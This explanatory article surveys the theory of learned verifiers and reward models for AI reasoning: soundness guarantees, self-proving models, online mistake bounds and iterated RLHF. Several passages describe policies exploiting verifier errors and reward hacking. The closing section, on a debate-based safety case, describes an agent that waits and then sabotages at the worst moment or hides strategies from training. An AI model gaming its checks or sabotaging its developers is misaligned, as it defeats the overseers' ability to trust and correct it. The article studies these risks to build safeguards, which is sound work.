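Learning theorists call such classes intersection-closed and have known the method since the 1980s as the closure algorithm. It returns the smallest member of the class that accepts all the positive examples. For infinite intersection-closed classes, the required sample size grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

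Balcan and colleagues also apply it to puzzles in which a solution is a path through a set of states and the learner doesn't know which moves are legal. The puzzle of the farmer who ferries a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river has 16 states and 120 pairs of states, so there are 2^120 possible rulebooks. With r and δ at 1%, the formula still gives a sample size of only 8,778 traces.

In these examples, the verifier can tell which rule or move each step uses. When a step is written in ordinary language, the rule it relies on may be unclear, and a policy could write steps that make an invalid rule look valid. If the verifier uses a learned model to identify the rules, the soundness proof does not cover that model's errors.

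### When the assumptions fail

All three kinds of verifier assume that H contains a perfect verifier. Balcan and colleagues illustrate their results with K language models as candidate verifiers. The intersection of these models accepts a solution only if every remaining model accepts it, but this rule is sound only if one of the K models never makes a mistake. Current models are far from perfect, and Iyengar found that they often accept the same wrong answers on competition mathematics.

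If no candidate verifier is perfect, a learner that sees every correct trace can still choose the one that fails on the fewest training problems. Its failure rate on new problems is at most ε above that of the best candidate. With ε = 1%, if the best candidate is unsound or incomplete on 5% of problems, the learned verifier may fail on up to 6%. The proof also requires about 383,000 training problems instead of 1,847, because the sample size now grows with 1/ε². A policy optimized to pass the verifier may find an accepted faulty trace on every problem where the verifier is unsound.

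The cautious rule has no comparable fallback. If every candidate in H accepts a certain fallacy, the intersection accepts it too. The rule is also sensitive to labelling errors. A single faulty trace among the training examples eliminates the true verifier, because the true verifier rejects that trace, and the soundness proof requires the true verifier to remain a candidate. In the class of rule subsets, one training solution that divides by zero would add the invalid rule to the collection, and the verifier would then accept every later solution that combined this rule with others in the collection.

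The gold standard g also defines what counts as correct. A complete verifier therefore accepts any mistake that g contains, and a sound verifier must reject a policy's valid proof if g never produces proofs of that kind. This matters when developers use the verifier to train a policy meant to outperform its teachers.

The learner that is given every correct trace also needs new problems to come from the same distribution as the training problems. A system that writes its own practice problems could concentrate on the 1% where the verifier is unsound. If no problem becomes more than ten times as common, the share of such problems can grow at most tenfold, by the earlier argument about likelihood ratios. The cautious rule doesn't accept faulty traces even when the distribution changes, but it may reject nearly everything on unfamiliar problems.

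### Training the prover instead of the verifier

Soundness on every input is easier to achieve if people write the verifier by hand, prove it sound, and train only the model that has to convince it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model trained this way a self-proving model. It is an earlier version of their 2025 paper on worst-case guarantees.

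The model receives an input, writes an answer, and then responds to one or more rounds of questions from the verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer. For any model and any wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, the soundness error. The model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer to a random input with probability at least β. Because the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted is at most s, the model answers correctly with probability at least β − s.

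If a verifier accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most s, then the probability that it accepts at least one in n attempts is at most ns, by the union bound. This requires the verifier to use fresh random questions each time, which the policy cannot know in advance. If s is one in a million, the probability that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds is at most 0.1%, regardless of how the policy was trained.

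Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For example, a model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, along with two integers, 1 and −1, as proof. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 equals 53 and that 53 divides both inputs. These checks are enough for any positive answer. A number that divides both inputs can't be larger than their greatest common divisor. A sum of multiples of the inputs is a multiple of that divisor, so if the sum is positive, it can't be smaller than the divisor. The soundness error is therefore zero, and the verifier needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

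They propose two training methods. In one, transcript learning, the model learns to imitate records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. An existing algorithm can produce these records if it finds proofs efficiently, as Euclid's algorithm does here. When proofs are hard to find, developers can sometimes start from a proof and construct a matching problem, but the model may then learn quirks of the construction.

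In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This method needs no records, but the model must already succeed some of the time, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with transcript learning.

The paper proves that transcript learning reaches any target β below 1 given enough records, but the proof assumes that the training objective is concave, which is generally false for neural networks. The paper has no convergence theorem for reinforcement learning.

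In the experiments, a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters learned from pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The annotated version of transcript learning also shows the model some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
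| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, nearly 39% of the answers were correct but lacked a valid proof, so the verifier rejected them. This is a large loss of completeness, but it caused no false acceptances. Reinforcement learning then optimized the model directly against the verifier. Such optimization degrades outputs when the judge is a learned reward model, but here it raised the share of proved answers by 18 percentage points, and every accepted answer was still correct.

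The reinforcement learning run took more than a month on one GPU, while the runs that compared different amounts of annotation took about 75 minutes each. The models trained with annotations proved answers for some pairs of numbers that needed more steps of Euclid's algorithm than the annotations showed, so they had learned to do more than copy the steps.

This approach requires a formal definition of a correct answer and a verifier proved sound for that definition. In principle, interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. But each task in these experiments would need its own verifier and its own trained model, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that the method relies on hand-crafted verifiers. No one has such a verifier for informal mathematical arguments, which Balcan and colleagues want to cover.

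Developers have adopted the training method more readily than the soundness requirement. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used way to train language models, as an implementation of their method with a KL penalty added. But Paradise, one of Amit's co-authors, writes in the lecture slides *Self-Proving Models* (2026) that the verifiers in such work "have rarely been provably sound". Paradise leaves open whether a verifier that is sound only on average would still give a useful guarantee or would encourage models to exploit its errors.

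## Verifiers that keep learning from what the generator sends them

A learned verifier rarely comes with a proof of soundness, but it can improve if an expert corrects it while it is in use. Learning theorists study this in the online model. In each round, the verifier judges one solution, the expert reveals the correct verdict, and the verifier may change before the next round. The solutions can come from anywhere, including a policy that uses all the earlier verdicts to choose the solution most likely to fool the current verifier.

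The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Adaptive conformal prediction is also given the correct answer after each prediction, but it keeps the share of misses near a fixed target, so the total number of misses keeps growing as the sequence gets longer.

Suppose one of a million candidate verifiers is perfect. The learner keeps every candidate that has been right so far and gives the majority's verdict. Each time that verdict is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining candidates. The perfect candidate always remains, and a million can be halved only 19 times before less than one candidate would be left, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

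### A budget for false acceptances

Nineteen mistakes may be too many if all are false acceptances. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and three co-authors therefore count two kinds of mistake separately. The verifier again predicts the first faulty step, and the expert then reveals where the first fault is. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it names a step that is too late or misses the fault, and a completeness mistake if it names a step that is too early. The developer sets a limit k on soundness mistakes, and the goal is to keep total mistakes low without exceeding that limit.

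With a budget of zero wrong acceptances, the verifier has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each wrong rejection may eliminate only one candidate, so with a million candidates the verifier can make 999,999 mistakes.

A budget of one wrong acceptance greatly lowers the limit on total mistakes. Suppose the verifier rejects a step if at least 1,000 remaining candidates reject it, and accepts it otherwise. Each wrong rejection then eliminates at least 1,000 candidates, so there can be at most 999 wrong rejections. If the verifier wrongly accepts a step, only the candidates that rejected it remain, at most 999 of them. The verifier has then used its budget and must be fully cautious, so it can make at most 998 more mistakes. The total is at most 1,998. This limit falls to 1,413 if the threshold instead starts at 1,414 and drops by one after each wrong rejection.

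| Soundness mistakes allowed | Upper bound on all mistakes, for a million candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 13 or more | 19 |

### The mistake tree

These figures come from a mistake tree, which describes an adversary's plan. Each node holds a partial solution whose last step the verifier must judge. The adversary declares the opposite of whatever the verifier decides and moves down the matching branch to the next node. It can do this only while at least one candidate agrees with all the declared answers.

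If both kinds of mistake count equally, the adversary wants a tree in which every path is long. The depth of the largest complete tree is the Littlestone dimension of the class, named after Nick Littlestone, who published the optimal algorithm in 1988. This dimension equals the smallest number of mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee.

A verifier with a soundness budget of k never takes a path with more than k soundness mistakes, so only paths with at most k matter. The soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension is the largest m for which some tree has all of those paths at least m steps long. *Verify to Amplify* proves that one algorithm stays within the budget and makes at most m mistakes in total, and that no deterministic algorithm with the same budget can guarantee fewer.

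The table follows from counting paths. We can cut each path off at step m or at its (k + 1)th soundness mistake, whichever comes first. The number of paths is then

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m steps. Two different paths disagree about some partial solution, so each needs its own candidate. The sum therefore can't exceed the number of candidates. For k = 0 the sum is 1 + m, which gives the 999,999 in the table.

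The optimal algorithm compares the two mistakes it could make on a step. If it wrongly rejects the step, the candidates that accept it remain and the budget is unchanged. If it wrongly accepts the step, the candidates that reject it remain and the budget falls by one. The algorithm computes the dimension in each case and gives the verdict that would leave the smaller dimension if it were wrong. This may take far too much computation for realistic classes.

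Many classes do much better than the table. When each candidate rejects exactly one trace, as in the hard example for cautious learners, a budget of one reduces the total from 999,999 mistakes to one, because the verifier accepts everything until the expert points out the faulty trace. For the subsets of 20 inference rules, the cautious verifier is always sound and makes at most 20 mistakes, because it learns at least one valid rule from each mistake.

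Another class combines two groups of possible steps. The first has 100 steps, of which an unknown 30 are faulty, and the second has a million steps, of which one is faulty. The lowest total that can be guaranteed is 31 mistakes, but this requires a budget of 31 soundness mistakes. With a budget of one, the total rises only to 71, but with a budget of zero it rises to 1,000,069.

Some infinite classes allow no guarantee below a certain budget. In one of them, a step is a vector in ten-dimensional space, and whether it is correct depends on an unknown direction. An adversary can cause mistakes forever if the budget is eight or less, but with a budget of nine the verifier makes at most nine mistakes in total.

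### Filtering the steps of a weak policy

A verifier that checks single steps can greatly improve a weak policy. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the policy gets each step right half the time if the earlier steps are right. It then writes a correct solution about once in a million attempts, so a verifier that checks only finished solutions would have to check about a million on average to find a correct one. If a perfect verifier instead checks every step and the policy gets up to ten tries at each, the policy fails at a given step with probability 1/1,024 and completes a correct solution 98% of the time.

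The gain depends on the verifier's soundness. If the verifier accepts every correct step and 1% of faulty ones, about 99% of the steps it accepts are correct. Over 20 steps, about 18% of finished solutions would then contain a fault. That share would be higher if the policy learned which faulty steps pass.

*Verify to Amplify* turns a mistake bound into a guarantee for the policy and verifier together. It adapts an argument that Littlestone published in 1989.

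1. The developer draws problems from a fixed distribution. On each one, the policy proposes steps, the verifier filters them, and the expert corrects the verifier if it errs.
2. The developer saves every version of the verifier that this process produces.
3. The developer tests the saved versions on new problems and keeps one that rarely makes either kind of mistake.

At least one version is probably good, because if every version erred on a large share of problems, the mistakes in the first step would soon exceed the mistake bound.

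The resulting system either gives a solution or says "I don't know". Let Mₛ and M꜀ be the verifier's limits on soundness and completeness mistakes, and let ε be the total error rate the developer will accept. The system gives a faulty solution to at most a fraction εMₛ/(Mₛ + M꜀) of problems. With a million candidates, a limit of one soundness mistake and an ε of 1%, that is about seven problems in a million. The system may also say "I don't know" on about 1% of the problems that the policy could solve with a perfect verifier, plus a small allowance for chance.

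The proof uses about 1.1 million training problems in the first step, with a 1% chance of failure. For the 20-step policy above, the expert might have to label up to 320 proposed steps per problem, or about 360 million in total. A budget of zero would eliminate faulty solutions but raise the number of problems to 800 million. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and someone has already listed them, a computer can look up the labels. The policy's proposals can still depend on the verifier's verdicts.

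The theorem requires the policy to have at least a fixed chance of writing a correct next step after any correct beginning it reaches. A valid step that leads to a dead end breaks this condition, so the expert must also check that each step makes progress. With several policies, it is enough for one of them to have this chance at each step.

The policy may react to rejections, but it must react the same way in training and in use. If a developer later trains the policy against the frozen verifier, the figure of seven in a million no longer applies. The online mistake bound still holds, but only if the expert keeps correcting the verifier. Both guarantees also assume that one candidate verifier is perfect and that the expert's labels are correct. The paper leaves noisy labels and classes with no perfect verifier to future work.

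### Recordings of a perfect verifier

A developer could instead record the policy working with an expert verifier and train a new verifier to imitate the expert's verdicts, which is called behaviour cloning. *Verify to Amplify* proves that behaviour cloning can produce a much less sound verifier from the same number of examples.

The proof uses the class with two groups of steps. The policy usually proposes a step from the large group, which has a single faulty step, and occasionally proposes one from the small group. If the verifier ever rejects a correct step, the policy begins to propose the faulty step half the time. The expert never rejects a correct step, so the recordings never show this behaviour. A verifier trained on them will probably reject some correct step that they don't include, and the policy will then begin to propose the faulty step, which the verifier has no way to recognize.

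Let n be the size of the small group and m the number of recordings. Any verifier trained on the recordings either rejects correct steps at least 4.7% of the time or accepts a faulty one at a rate of at least order n/m. Training on the verifier's own interactions lowers the false acceptance rate to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, and gives a false rejection rate of about n/m. The proof uses a contrived policy, and its constants are small. If a third of the small group is faulty, the lower bound on false acceptances is n/(1,024m).

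### Retraining a reward model on the policy's new outputs

Developers already use a rougher form of online learning when they retrain reward models on a policy's latest outputs. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well this prevents overoptimization in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

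In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and optimized a policy against it. After one round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences, provided each round's training restarted from the original policy.

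Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. But using only the latest 1,000 comparisons also kept the gold score positive, so the improvement did not come only from more data. Gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. In every round, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score widened again at high KL divergence, so each new reward model still had errors for the policy to exploit.

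Restarting the policy also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round from the previous round's policy, an overoptimized policy did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A mistake bound for the judge doesn't cover this damage because it limits only the number of errors the judge makes, not their effect on the policy.

Retraining is also not guaranteed to reach a stable point, where training the reward model again on the outputs it led to would leave it unchanged. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that guarantees convergence if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the data. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy.

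Updating more often can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model and a policy with 9 billion parameters after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 simulated human choices, the policy matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. Part of the gain came from using the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pairs to label. Fresh labels alone did not keep training stable in earlier online methods, whose performance eventually collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to each training signal.

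*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the reward model on the old comparisons without new labels, weighting each comparison by the product of its two responses' likelihood ratios. On summarization and chatbot tasks, this produced significantly better policies than standard training. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. If each response's ratio can reach 100, a weight can reach 10,000, and offsetting it would take 10,000 squared, or 100 million, times as many comparisons. Old comparisons therefore can't replace new labels once the policy has moved far from the one that produced them.

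Retraining also helps outside text. *CoRe* (2026) found that when the reward model for a video generator was fixed, scores rose while image quality fell, so it continually refits the reward model on the generator's latest samples. But new outputs help only if they are labeled correctly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other may settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

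### Online guarantees in arguments for AI safety

Some proposals for making advanced AI systems safe rely on online training, in which developers keep training a system on the decisions it makes in use. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. In these settings, the system may err on unfamiliar inputs, but online training corrects it before the losses become large.

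Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a formula for this. Let ρ be the most that one decision can lose, d the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss relative to an aligned system is at most of order

ρd√T.

Suppose one decision can lose at most $10 and developers update the system every 100 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the bound on total loss is $1 million over a million decisions, or $1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. If the training signal leaves a share ε′ of decisions wrong, the bound gains a term ρε′T, which adds ρε′ per decision however large T is.

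A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The one that Buhl and colleagues sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge, here a model that simulates human judgement, decides who wins. The argument has four main claims:

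1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Online training keeps the error rate low during use.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

To support the fourth claim, developers would have the agent work in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and deliver a research paper. They would then reset the data centre and use the paper only if it passed repeated debates. The hope is that successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent could take in one period.

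An average error rate gives only weak support for this. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per period with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors were independent, ten or more would occur in about one period in nine million. But an agent with the same average could make no errors in nine periods and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Developers would therefore also need evidence about how errors cluster.

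A limit on total mistakes has a similar gap because it does not restrict when the mistakes happen. If a verifier can make at most 19 mistakes and has made three, it may still make 16 more. Correct verdicts do not lower that number unless they also rule out candidates. A policy could send routine solutions for years and then a faulty one when a false acceptance would do the most harm. The expert's correction would prevent a repeat but not the first disaster. Buhl and colleagues therefore say that their third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings. They suggest applying similar training to candidate actions before the agent carries them out, but expect this to solve only part of the problem.

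The expert also has to notice the mistakes. If the expert never corrects a false acceptance, the verifier doesn't update, and the policy can repeat the same trick indefinitely. Random checks help if the policy can't predict them. An expert who checks 1% of verdicts catches one mistake in 100 on average, so a limit of 19 mistakes becomes an expected limit of 1,900. With a soundness budget of one, the verifier can make up to 100 false acceptances on average.

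In the debate proposal, a learned judge provides the training signal. If that judge and the people it imitates share a bias, online training will reinforce answers that exploit the bias, and the developers will not record those answers as mistakes. Buhl and colleagues list accurate human input among the hardest parts of the case. They also cannot reliably show that the agent isn't avoiding certain strategies in training to keep them from being reinforced. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".
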